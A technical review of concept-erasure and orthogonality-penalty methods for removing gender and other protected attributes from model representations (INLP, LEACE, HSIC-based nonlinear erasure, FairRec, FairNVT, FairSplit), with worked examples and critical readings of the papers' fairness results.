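Each round removes one dimension, and each new weight vector is orthogonal to the earlier ones. One round is rarely enough, because it only stops the probe with weight vector w from working. Suppose four biographies, two of women and two of men, are each represented by two numbers. A support vector machine trained on them has weights proportional to (1, −1), which give both women's biographies a score of 2 and both men's a score of 0.

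| Biography | Original | Probe direction removed | Mean difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Woman 2 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Man 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Man 2 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

After the first round, the women's representations still average (1, 1) and the men's average (0, 0), so a new probe can classify three of the four correctly. A second round removes the direction (1, 1) and turns every representation into (0, 0), which erases everything else along with gender. Removing the original mean difference, (2, 0), instead takes one step and keeps the second entry.

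Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested this shortcut on word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. A single projection along the mean difference protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, but INLP did better on WEAT.

INLP works as intended against linear probes. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to GloVe word vectors, the accuracy of a linear gender probe fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from pairs such as he/she reduced it only to 80.7%. But after 35 rounds, a neural network with one hidden layer could still identify the gender association of 85% of words.

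They represented the biographies in three ways: as word counts, as summed FastText word vectors, and as the output of the language model BERT. They trained 300 probes for BERT, whose representations have 768 entries.

| Representation | Occupation accuracy, before → after | Gap in true positive rates, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 points |
| FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 points |
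| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 points |

With FastText, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its percentage of women fell from 0.896 to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had lowered it only to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns from the text, which suggests that much of the gender signal lies in other words.

Ravfogel and colleagues made one change to the method for this experiment, training the probe in each round on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation. Otherwise, gender might be hidden in the dataset as a whole but still recoverable within an occupation, such as among nurses. This matters because the gap in true positive rates compares men and women in the same occupation.

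### When every linear probe fails

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an edit must remove to defeat all linear probes. They proved that the following three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Every group has the same average representation.
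- Every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.

Suppose first that the groups have the same average representation. A linear predictor then has the same average output in each group. With a convex loss, replacing each group's outputs with their average never increases the expected loss (Jensen's inequality), so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

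Conversely, suppose no linear predictor beats the constant guess under the logistic loss, which is convex. The loss must then have a slope of zero at the constant guess, where all the weights are zero and the predicted probability is π, the share of people coded 1. With Z for the representation and S for the attribute, the slope with respect to the weights is

E[(π − S)Z] = −Cov(Z, S)

so every covariance is zero. The covariances are proportional to the differences between the groups' averages, so the averages are equal as well.

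Many edits can make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W = Σ^(−1/2) whitens the representations, P projects onto the whitened covariances with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For two groups with mean difference d and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

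r(z) = z − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

The edit moves each person along the mean difference d, by an amount that depends on their score in the direction Σ⁻¹d. For the four biographies, μ = (1, 0), d = (2, 0) and Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], so Σ⁻¹d = (2, −2) and dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 4. Woman 1 is at (3, 1), which is (2, 1) from the average. The fraction of d to subtract is (2 × 2 − 2 × 1)/4 = ½, which moves her to (2, 1). Man 1 moves from (1, 1) to the same point, and the other two people both move to (0, −1). Everyone moves a distance of 1, so the mean squared distance is 1. Setting every first entry to its average of 1 would also equalise the groups, but with a mean squared distance of 2.

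A weight vector orthogonal to d gives the groups equal average scores, but this protects only one classifier. Someone who trains another on the same representations will get different weights. If d is zero, every weight vector w gives the groups equal average scores, because w · d is always zero. The cosine with d is then undefined, and the cosine with the old d no longer matters. For example, after the edit, a classifier with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the old d, yet it gives the two women scores of 2 and 0 and the two men the same scores.

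The guarantee covers only losses and average scores. Belrose and colleagues add that every linear classifier then satisfies statistical parity, but this holds for average scores, not approval rates. The earlier classifier accepts 15.9% of group A and 30.9% of group B, even though the groups have equal averages. If the groups are the same size, guessing "B" for everyone it accepts and "A" for everyone else is right 57.5% of the time. A linear rule can therefore beat a coin toss in accuracy even when no linear predictor beats a constant guess in logistic loss.

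### Equal averages overall, unequal scores within an occupation

LEACE reduced a logistic regression probe for gender to chance accuracy on BERT representations of the biographies. The occupation classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 15.8 points. Anyone who trains a classifier on edited representations is doing the same thing, so most of the reduction in the gap may disappear in practice.

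One reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for women and men over the whole population. Suppose 80 of 100 nurses are women, as are 20 of 100 surgeons. A "nurse" score of 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon would average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Erasure requires these averages to be equal. If nurses still score 1 point more than surgeons of the same gender, women must score 0.6 less than men in the same occupation. For example, female nurses could score 0.7, male nurses 1.3, female surgeons −0.3 and male surgeons 0.3. Both genders then average 0.5, but the classifier recognises male nurses more easily than female ones.

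He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for a task with two classes. The covariance between the representation and gender splits into two parts:

Cov(Z, S) = average covariance within occupations + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of nurses, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of women among nurses and surgeons, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two occupations' average representations. Global erasure makes the left side zero. If the shares of women differ and the average representations still differ, the last term is not zero, so the representation must still covary with gender within at least one occupation. This is the linear counterpart of the conflict between statistical independence and equalized odds.

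He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes the covariances within each class and allows gender to remain predictable from the class itself, an aim similar to that of INLP's probes for single occupations. They tested TC-LEACE on CelebA and on chest radiographs, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. Chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE, and TC-LEACE kept this leakage within a preset margin of LEACE's. Its main benefit is therefore better predictions rather than much stronger protection.

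Erasure within classes can also reduce accuracy sharply when the attribute and the label are strongly associated. Ravfogel and colleagues found this when they classified tweets in African American English and Standard American English as happy or sad, again training each probe on a single class. When each class contained equal numbers of both dialects, INLP reduced accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The gap in true positive rates also fell the most at this imbalance, from 45 to 15 points.

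### When the next classifier is linear

Many downstream classifiers are linear, so a defender of linear erasure can argue that information only a nonlinear probe can find does no harm. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that this is largely right for yes-or-no decisions. A linear rule that approves or refuses applicants can also be used to guess their gender, so the earlier link between a probe's accuracy and the demographic parity gap also applies when the probe and the classifier are both linear. If women and men are equally numerous and no linear rule can guess gender with more than 51% accuracy, no linear classifier can have a parity gap above 2 percentage points.

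The premise is about accuracy, so equal average representations do not establish it, as the 57.5% example shows. To check it, an auditor would need to look for the most accurate linear rule at any threshold, not just fit a logistic regression. The result concerns demographic parity, so it does not rule out different true positive rates within an occupation.

The defence can fail completely when there are more than two classes. Suppose women's representations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), men's are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and all four are equally common. Both genders average (0, 0), so a logistic regression probe learns nothing. Now let a classifier choose among four occupations, using these weights:

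| Occupation | Weights | Who receives this label |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1, 1) | Half of the women |
| Teacher | (−1, −1) | The other half of the women |
| Surgeon | (−1, 1) | Half of the men |
| Professor | (1, −1) | The other half of the men |

Each occupation's score has the same average for women and men, but everyone's gender can be determined from the predicted occupation. This is possible because the scores are linear, but the prediction is the occupation with the highest score, and choosing the highest is a nonlinear step.

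Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell erased gender from BERT representations of the biographies with a projection learned by adversarial training. Linear probes then predicted gender with accuracy at most 2% above the majority rate. For 15 random pairs of occupations, a classifier's predictions revealed little about gender. But with four to eight labels, the researchers could train a linear classifier whose predicted labels revealed gender almost perfectly. They trained this classifier to expose gender rather than predict occupations, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary occupation classifier would reveal.

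### Later layers and nonlinear erasure

A neural network can undo linear erasure in its next layer. In the example with four occupations, suppose that layer contains two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One receives z₁ + z₂ and the other −z₁ − z₂. Their outputs add up to 2 for every woman and 0 for every man, so the mean difference between women and men goes from 0 to 2.

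Belrose and colleagues respond with *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the edits in order because each one changes the inputs to later layers. They tested scrubbing by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models. The prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses linear information about parts of speech, but the experiment did not test whether scrubbing makes decisions about people fairer. Belrose and colleagues also leave open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode protected attributes nonlinearly.

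Other researchers try to remove nonlinear information directly, which Saillenfest and Lemberger describe as a largely open problem in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025). In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti train a series of encoders to reduce the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the representation and gender. HSIC compares pairs of people and is high when those with similar representations tend to share a gender. With a suitable kernel, its population value is zero only if the representation and gender are independent. The encoders are also trained to preserve information about the original representation and, if labels are available, the occupation.

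Akbari and colleagues measured leakage by training several nonlinear probes on the biographies and reporting the most accurate one. The best earlier method left the probe 8 points above chance for ordinary BERT representations and 14 points above chance for a version of BERT fine-tuned on the task. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced the probe to approximately chance. Occupation accuracy fell less for Llama and DeepSeek than for BERT, and with occupation labels the drop was mild for DeepSeek even at full erasure.

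Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily an inherent link in the real world. Yet a better model cannot remove it entirely. In the example of nurses and surgeons, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses. A prediction independent of gender must call the same share of each group nurses, so its error rates for women and men add up to at least 60%, and it misclassifies at least 30% of people overall. This minimum is lower when gender and occupation are less strongly associated.

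*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder produces the erased representation. The decoder receives both this representation and the person's gender, so the representation doesn't have to contain gender for the reconstruction to be accurate. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with HSIC. On the biographies, this method gave a better trade-off than Obliviator, even when only Obliviator used occupation labels.

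Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is exactly independent of gender, no other gender-independent representation computed from the input keeps more information. The proof assumes that everything else in the input is independent of gender, but in biographies, occupation and gender are associated. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption caused only small losses. The theorem also describes an ideal solution, which training on a finite sample may not reach.

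### How much perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) puts an upper limit on what any perfect erasure can preserve. Let Z be the original representation, Z′ the edited one and S the attribute. If Z′ is independent of S, then

I(Z′; Z) ≤ H(Z | S)

The left side of the bound is the information that the edited representation keeps about the original, and the right side is the uncertainty about the original once the attribute is known. In the first example with four biographies, the original representation carries 2 bits. Once gender is known, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so a perfect edit can keep at most 1 bit. LEACE reaches this limit by keeping the second entry, while two rounds of INLP keep nothing. The bound assumes a finite set of representations, each of which occurs in only one group, and for some datasets no edit can reach it.

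Many ordinary networks may also be unable to erase gender perfectly. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) argues that a network without randomness cannot remove information if its activation functions never map different inputs to the same output. Each layer would then only rearrange the information about gender. The argument excludes networks with ReLU units, and the paper notes that low numerical precision can also make removal possible. The proof assumes that each layer is one-to-one, but a weight matrix can merge different inputs, as LEACE does when it moves woman 1 and man 1 to the same point. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that typical trained layers erase gender, but it does not prove that deterministic erasure is impossible. It does explain why a representation can still contain the attribute when a few probes fail to detect it.

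No set of probes can prove that a representation contains no information about an attribute. Belrose and colleagues point out that the representation could in principle contain an encrypted version of the attribute that no practical probe could read. They conjecture that no tractable method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

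In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) question whether removing all information about a concept is the right goal. In their example, a language model uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One entry of the representation encodes number and the other encodes the verb. Removing the number entry still leaves 0.88 bits of information about number, because it can be inferred from the verb. Removing that information too would require erasing the verb. They propose breaking this correlation before measuring the information, by treating the part of the representation that encodes the concept as independent of the rest. Under that standard, an edited biography could still contain "nurse" even though most nurses are women.

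## Training with a cosine penalty: news recommendation and face classification

Erasure methods edit representations that a model has already learned. FairNVT instead trains the model with a cosine penalty that pushes each person's task embedding towards a right angle with their sensitive embedding. The sensitive embedding differs from person to person, unlike a mean difference.

### Two embeddings for each news reader

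*FairRec* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to news recommendation. If men click on sports more often and women on fashion, a system that learns from clicks can end up showing almost every man sports and almost every woman fashion. A man who likes both will then see little fashion news. Wu and colleagues therefore consider recommendations unfair to the extent that someone could guess the reader's gender from them.

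Their model computes both embeddings from the headlines a user has clicked. A classifier learns to predict gender from the sensitive embedding, u_b. An adversary, which is another gender classifier, tries to predict gender from the task embedding, u_d, while training changes u_d to make the adversary fail. The adversary is imperfect, so u_d could fool it and still contain gender information. For this reason, Wu and colleagues add a cosine penalty, averaged over U users:

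L_D = (1/U) Σ |u_b · u_d| / (‖u_b‖ ‖u_d‖)

(The paper prints the length of u_d twice in the denominator, which would not give a cosine.) The full loss is

L = L_R + λ_G L_G + λ_D L_D − λ_A L_A

where L_R measures errors in predicting clicks, L_G the errors of the gender classifier and L_A the errors of the adversary. All three weights are 0.5. During training, the score of an article with embedding e is (u_b + u_d) · e, so the sensitive embedding can account for clicks that go with gender. When the system recommends news, it uses only u_d · e.

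The data came from 10,000 users over one month. Only 4,228 had given their gender, 2,484 of them men and 1,744 women. For everyone else, training used only the click loss and the cosine penalty, which needs no gender labels.

To measure fairness, Wu and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women and had each system rank all the articles. They trained a new classifier to predict a user's gender from the top-ranked articles and tested it on other users.

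| System | Gender predicted from the top article | Gender predicted from the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender (NRMS) | 63.1% | 70.1% |
| One embedding with an adversary | 58.9% | 66.7% |
| FairRec | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| Random ranking | 50.1% | 50.0% |

FairRec's recommendations revealed little more about gender than random ones, and were only slightly less accurate than the ordinary system's. The probability of ranking a clicked article above an ignored one fell from 62.9% to 62.0%. For one woman who had clicked on a story about a baseball player, the ordinary system gave an article about a football coach a score of 0.24, while FairRec gave it 0.81.

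Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing the cosine penalty made gender easier to predict from the top ten recommended articles, as did removing the gender classifier or the adversary. In another test, they switched off the adversary and varied λ_D. A larger λ_D made gender harder to predict, but click predictions got worse when it was too large. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the recommendations less dependent on gender. It doesn't show that the task embedding was independent of gender, because they only tried to predict gender from the recommended articles, not from the embedding.

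FairRec's scoring method may explain why the penalty helped. FairRec takes the dot product of each embedding with the same article embedding, so corresponding entries have the same meaning in both. Suppose the sensitive embeddings of all women point in a direction g, from sports towards fashion, and those of all men point the opposite way. If a task embedding is orthogonal to g, an article's position on that scale doesn't affect the score from that embedding. Here the penalty works like Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection of word vectors, and it can miss gender information in other directions for the same reason. But the sensitive embeddings need not lie along one line, and in many networks corresponding entries of the two embeddings don't have the same meaning.

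### A rotated copy of the same information

Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, describe orthogonality between the two embeddings as "a proxy for independence". A simple example shows how this proxy can fail. Suppose a network obtains each person's task embedding by rotating their sensitive embedding a quarter turn:

| Person | Sensitive embedding | Task embedding | Dot product |
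|---|---|---|---|
| Any woman | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Any man | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |

The cosine is zero for everyone, so the penalty is at its minimum, but the sign of the task embedding's second entry still reveals everyone's gender.

The same trick works whatever the embedding contains. A quarter turn changes (a, b) to (−b, a), and their dot product is −ab + ab = 0. In an embedding with 768 entries, the network could rotate 384 such pairs. Someone who knows the rotation can reverse it and recover all the original information. Teneggi and Sulam's lemma shows that orthogonality and independence differ for two fixed vectors, and here they can differ even more because the network can choose both vectors for each person.

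The penalty can also be high when the task embedding is independent of gender. Suppose the task embedding is (1, 0) for people who smile and (−1, 0) for people who don't, and smiling is equally common among women and men. If the sensitive embedding is (1, 1) for women and (1, −1) for men, everyone's cosine is 0.71 or −0.71, and its square is 0.5. Training would therefore change a task embedding that contains no gender information. Subtracting the average sensitive embedding, (1, 0), would make every cosine zero, but neither FairRec nor FairNVT centres the embeddings.

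A real network may not learn a rotated copy, but the cosine penalty does not discourage it from doing so. If gender helps with the task, the task loss favours keeping gender in the task embedding, so some other part of the training has to counteract this.

Sarhan and colleagues' experiments support this point. Their method pulls the distributions of the two embeddings towards fixed Gaussians with orthogonal means, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), rather than computing a cosine between each person's embeddings. A separate entropy loss maximizes a classifier's uncertainty about the sensitive attribute given the task embedding. On four of five datasets, using either term alone brought no noticeable improvement over training the two branches with neither. The exception was a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, where the "sensitive" attribute was the type of object. Sarhan and colleagues suggest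 that orthogonality alone was not enough because it "does not enforce independence of random variables".

The benefits of their orthogonality term are also hard to attribute to the angle, because pulling everyone's embedding towards the same Gaussian limits how much information each embedding can carry about a person, wherever the Gaussian is centred.

### FairNVT and the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

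Tang and colleagues combine FairNVT's squared-cosine penalty with several other protections. For classifying faces, the frozen network is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The two trainable branches consist of small layers called adapters, and they produce a task embedding e_t and a sensitive embedding e_s, each with 768 entries. Together with the classifiers, they add 5.4 million trainable parameters, about 6% of the size of the original network. The method then works as follows:

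1. A classifier learns to predict the sensitive attribute from e_s, which encourages that information to collect there.
2. An orthogonality loss adds the average squared cosine between e_t and e_s to a measure of dependence between e_t and the attribute labels.
3. The method shrinks e_s to a length of at most 10 if it is longer, and adds random noise. In the main smiling experiment, the noise has a standard deviation of 50 in every entry.
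4. The task classifier receives e_t and the noisy e_s joined end to end, which Tang and colleagues call the fused embedding.
5. A parity loss penalises the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

The measure of dependence in the second step is HSIC, which Obliviator also uses to erase gender from biographies. For a batch of n people, its estimate is

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

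Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / 2σ²) measures the similarity between the task embeddings of persons i and j. It is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. Lᵢⱼ is 1 if the two people belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The matrix H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If the groups are the same size, HSIC is proportional to the average similarity within groups minus the average similarity between groups.

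HSIC can detect the rotated copy. Suppose two women have the task embedding (0, 1), two men have (0, −1), and σ is 1. Counting each person's similarity to themselves, the average similarity is 1 within groups and exp(−2), or about 0.14, between them, so HSIC is 4 × (1 − 0.14)/9, or about 0.38. If instead one woman and one man have (0, 1) and the other two people have (0, −1), both averages are about 0.57 and HSIC is 0. The squared cosine with the original sensitive embeddings is zero in both cases.

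The similarity measure determines which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. If HSIC uses dot products for both the embeddings and the labels, it equals the sum of the squared covariances between the embedding's entries and the group indicators. It is then zero whenever the groups have the same average embedding, which is Belrose and colleagues' condition for preventing linear probes from predicting the group. The exponential formula can also detect differences in the spread or shape of the groups' embeddings. An estimate from one batch is noisy, and training may reduce HSIC without eliminating the dependence.

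### How much of the improvement comes from orthogonality

Tang and colleagues added the components one at a time in two tasks on CelebA. One was to predict whether someone was smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and the other was to predict whether they had a big nose, with age as the attribute. Each row of the table also includes the components in the rows above it.

| Component added | Smiling: accuracy | Smiling: parity gap | Big nose: accuracy | Big nose: parity gap |
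|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter only | 89.6% | 16.4 points | 81.2% | 30.8 points |
| Parity loss | 91.4% | 11.1 points | 80.7% | 22.2 points |
| Sensitive adapter | 92.2% | 14.4 points | 83.0% | 27.3 points |
| Orthogonality loss | 92.5% | 12.3 points | 83.2% | 27.2 points |
| Noise | 93.1% | 9.1 points | 83.4% | 22.9 points |

The orthogonality loss cut the gap from 14.4 to 12.3 points for smiling, but only from 27.3 to 27.2 for big noses. Even the 2.1-point improvement may be due to HSIC rather than the squared cosine, because Tang and colleagues always added or removed the two together. The training settings may also differ between rows, since each row uses the settings that gave that version its highest accuracy.

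The order of the rows makes the orthogonality loss look more effective than it was. The previous step, adding the sensitive adapter, had increased the gap by 3.3 and 5.1 points, probably because the task classifier could now use the sensitive embedding without noise. The orthogonality loss reversed only part of that increase, so in both tasks the gap was still larger than with the parity loss and a single adapter. For big noses, even the full method had a slightly larger gap than that simpler version, though it was 2.7 points more accurate.

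A second experiment on smiling gives a clearer picture. Tang and colleagues switched the parity loss, the noise and the orthogonality loss on and off in every combination, with one run for each:

| Parity loss | Noise | Gap without orthogonality loss | Gap with orthogonality loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.1 points | 14.3 points |
| No | Yes | 14.8 points | 14.5 points |
| Yes | No | 8.6 points | 9.3 points |
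| Yes | Yes | 9.8 points | 9.1 points |

The orthogonality loss increased the gap in two comparisons and reduced it in two, and the average change was almost zero. The parity loss reduced the gap by at least 5 points in every comparison.

Changing the weights of the losses gave a similar result. With orthogonality loss weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the gap was 9.9, 10.2, 9.1 and 10.4 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that a moderate weight works best, but the full method's gap had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. As the weight of the parity loss rose from 0 to 0.01, 0.3 and 1, the gap fell from 14.5 points to 14.3, 9.1 and 5.7.

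In the main comparison, the full FairNVT method had a gap of 9.1 points on smiling, against 13.6 for the best competing method, and no competing method was more accurate. On big noses, the competing method FairVPT had a gap of 16.1 points, against 22.9 for FairNVT, with almost the same accuracy. These results support FairNVT's combination of methods, but they are weak evidence for the cosine penalty.

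Tang and colleagues also applied FairNVT to the online biographies used to test erasure, and swapped gendered words to see whether its predictions changed. For one nurse practitioner, replacing a woman's name and pronouns with a man's reduced an ordinary model's probability for "nurse" from 0.92 to 0.62, while FairNVT's rose from 0.89 to 0.93. For a dentist, however, a similar swap changed the ordinary model's probability by 0.03 and FairNVT's by 0.05. The paper prints ten such pairs, which is too few to show how often FairNVT's predictions depend on gender.

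### What a probe can recover despite the penalty

A defender of the orthogonality loss could say that its purpose is to keep sensitive information out of the task embedding, and that the parity loss is there to equalise predictions. Tang and colleagues measured this information by training probes on each embedding of the finished smiling model:

| Embedding | Accuracy of the gender probe |
|---|---|
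| Sensitive embedding | 99.0% |
| Task embedding | 68.3% |
| Sensitive embedding with noise | 51.7% |
| Fused embedding | 52.1% |
| Fused embedding, average of 5 noise draws | 63.6% |
| Fused embedding, average of 50 noise draws | 92.5% |

The task embedding therefore still contained gender information, despite the squared cosine and HSIC. (The paper's text gives the accuracy as about 80%, but its table lists 68.3%.) The probe's average accuracy for the two genders was 68.6%. If someone used this probe to make decisions, the approval rates for women and men would differ by 37 percentage points. The smiling classifier had a much smaller gap, but another classifier trained on the same embedding might not. Tang and colleagues warn against assuming that the task embedding is safe to reuse. They don't report how well a probe does on the task embedding without the orthogonality loss, so the loss's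 effect on leakage is unclear.

The 52.1% for the fused embedding is misleadingly low. That embedding includes the task embedding unchanged, so a probe that ignored the noisy half could reach 68.3%. Most likely, the noise overwhelmed the useful entries while the probe was learning. Probes with three and ten hidden layers reached only 52.2% and 52.4%, so a more complex probe does not always solve this problem. An auditor should also test the parts of a representation separately.

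Someone who can submit the same photograph repeatedly can remove much of the noise by averaging the results. With 50 draws, the standard deviation of the noise in each entry falls from 50 to 50/√50, or about 7. Before the noise is added, the sensitive embeddings have a length of at most 10, so those of women and men can be at most 20 apart. At that distance, the best probe on the noisy sensitive embedding would be right 58% of the time with one draw, 67% with five and 92% with 50. The 92% is close to the 92.5% that Tang and colleagues measured, so the method seems to hide gender in the sensitive embedding without removing it. The 58% suggests that even a single draw may reveal more than their probe found.

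### Embeddings that are orthogonal by design

FairSplit, which Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) describe in *FAIRSPLIT*, comes close to testing whether orthogonality is enough for independence. If it were, a method that guaranteed orthogonality would need no other protection. FairSplit assigns each entry of an embedding to either a Fair Space, which the task classifier receives, or a Sensitive Space, which it doesn't. For example, it might split (3, 4, 2) into (3, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 0). The two parts never have a nonzero entry in the same place, so their dot product is zero for every person, even before training.

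To assign an entry, FairSplit compares how much it varies among people with the same task label, V_y, with how much it varies among people in the same sensitive group, V_s. It computes

b = V_s / (V_y + V_s)

and puts the entry in the Fair Space if a running average of b is above 0.5. An entry that is nearly constant among smiling people and nearly constant among people who aren't smiling, but varies widely among women and among men, would go to the Fair Space. Training also uses HSIC twice, to reduce dependence on the attribute in the Fair Space and to increase it in the Sensitive Space.

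Shkabrii and colleagues tested versions of the method on CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The classifier predicted whether a face had the label "attractive". The table shows averages over five runs. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks faces with that label above others.

| Version | Parity gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 points | 84.5% |
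| HSIC penalty without a split | 26.6 points | 80.7% |
| Split, no losses on the Sensitive Space | 22.2 points | 80.1% |
| Full FairSplit | 18.3 points | 80.4% |
| FairSplit without the HSIC penalty on the Fair Space | 51.7 points | 82.9% |
| FairSplit trained with shuffled gender labels | 53.4 points | 85.4% |

In the last two versions, the two spaces were still exactly orthogonal, but fairness no longer improved. The result without the HSIC penalty is unstable, with a standard deviation of 26.6 points, and one of the five models gave everyone the same prediction. The result was steadier on a second dataset, where the task was to predict age group and the sensitive attribute was race. Removing the HSIC penalty there raised the gap from 12.6 to 33.4 points, above the 27.9 points from ordinary training.

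Still, combining the split with HSIC reduced the gap more than HSIC alone, and adding losses on the Sensitive Space reduced it further. A separate space for sensitive information seems to help when another part of the training measures dependence.

Even the full method left most of the gender information in the Fair Space. A linear probe recovered gender with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 85.7% on the entire embedding from ordinary training, and a probe with two hidden layers reached 94.5%. FairSplit cut the parity gap by about two-thirds even though the embedding its classifier used became slightly more revealing of gender. This is possible because the parity gap depends on how one classifier uses the embedding, and a probe can use it differently. On features from CLIP, a vision-language model, linear probes reached only 50% to 64% accuracy in four tasks, but nonlinear probes still reached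 89% to 97%.

Shkabrii and colleagues also prove an upper bound on what they call the demographic parity gap, for classifiers whose last step is linear. In the proof, this means the gap between the groups' average scores, so, like the covariance constraint, the bound does not limit the gap in approval rates. For two groups and a single score, the bound simplifies to

mean-score gap ≤ B √k ‖d‖

where k is the number of entries in the Fair Space, B is the largest absolute weight and d is the difference between the groups' average embeddings in that space. The gap itself is ‖w‖ ‖d‖ |cos(w, d)|, so the bound replaces the cosine with 1 and the length of the weights with the highest value it could have. The guarantee comes from making d small, and the angle between the two spaces plays no part in it. On the trained models, the bound was between 2.0 and 14.3 times the actual gap.

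### Orthogonal adapter weights

The penalty can also apply to a model's weights instead of its embeddings. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has no gender labels and a compliance officer who has them but cannot share them. Both start with the same frozen vision transformer and train low-rank adapters, which change a large weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B. The officer trains an adapter to predict gender and gives it to the developer, who then trains a task adapter with a penalty intended to make its matrices orthogonal to the officer's.

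This arrangement protects the labels, but it is less clear what the penalty does. The paper prints the part for the first matrix as

‖A_taskᵀ A_sensitive − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This is smallest when each column of one matrix has a dot product of 1 with the matching column of the other. For orthogonal columns, the formula should leave out I. If the experiments used the printed version, they rewarded the adapters for being similar.

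Even the corrected penalty would not make the information from the two adapters independent, for the same reason as with image concepts. If the adapters' inputs have covariance matrix Σ, the covariances between the outputs of the two A matrices are A_taskᵀ Σ A_sensitive, not A_taskᵀ A_sensitive.

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the penalty on CelebA and on UTKFace, another set of face photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table compares results with the penalty to those from ordinary training, averaged over three runs.

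| Prediction | Parity gap, ordinary → penalty | Gap in true positive rates, ordinary → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40 years old (UTKFace) | 20.4 → 20.7 points | 7.0 → 7.6 points |
| Smiling | 14.6 → 14.5 points | 4.2 → 4.2 points |
| Wearing a hat | 6.6 → 6.5 points | 2.8 → 1.2 points |
| Bald | 8.6 → 8.5 points | 43.3 → 1.7 points |

With the orthogonality penalty, the parity gap stayed almost unchanged in all four tasks and accuracy rose slightly in each. Adversarial training reduced the gap to 18.1 points for age and 11.6 for smiling, but accuracy fell by 2.5 and 2.9 points, and the gap for baldness rose to 12.8.

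Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that the penalty consistently reduces bias, but their strongest evidence is the true positive rate for baldness, and very few women in CelebA are bald. The reported rates imply that the ordinary model classified about 0.04% of women as bald, or roughly six of the 18,000 women in the test set. A few photographs can therefore change the true positive rate for women by many points, and the gap under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 18 points over the three runs. The fall in the gap from 43.3 to 1.7 points may be real, but a task with more positive examples in both groups would test the penalty better.

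## Hiring decisions by language models

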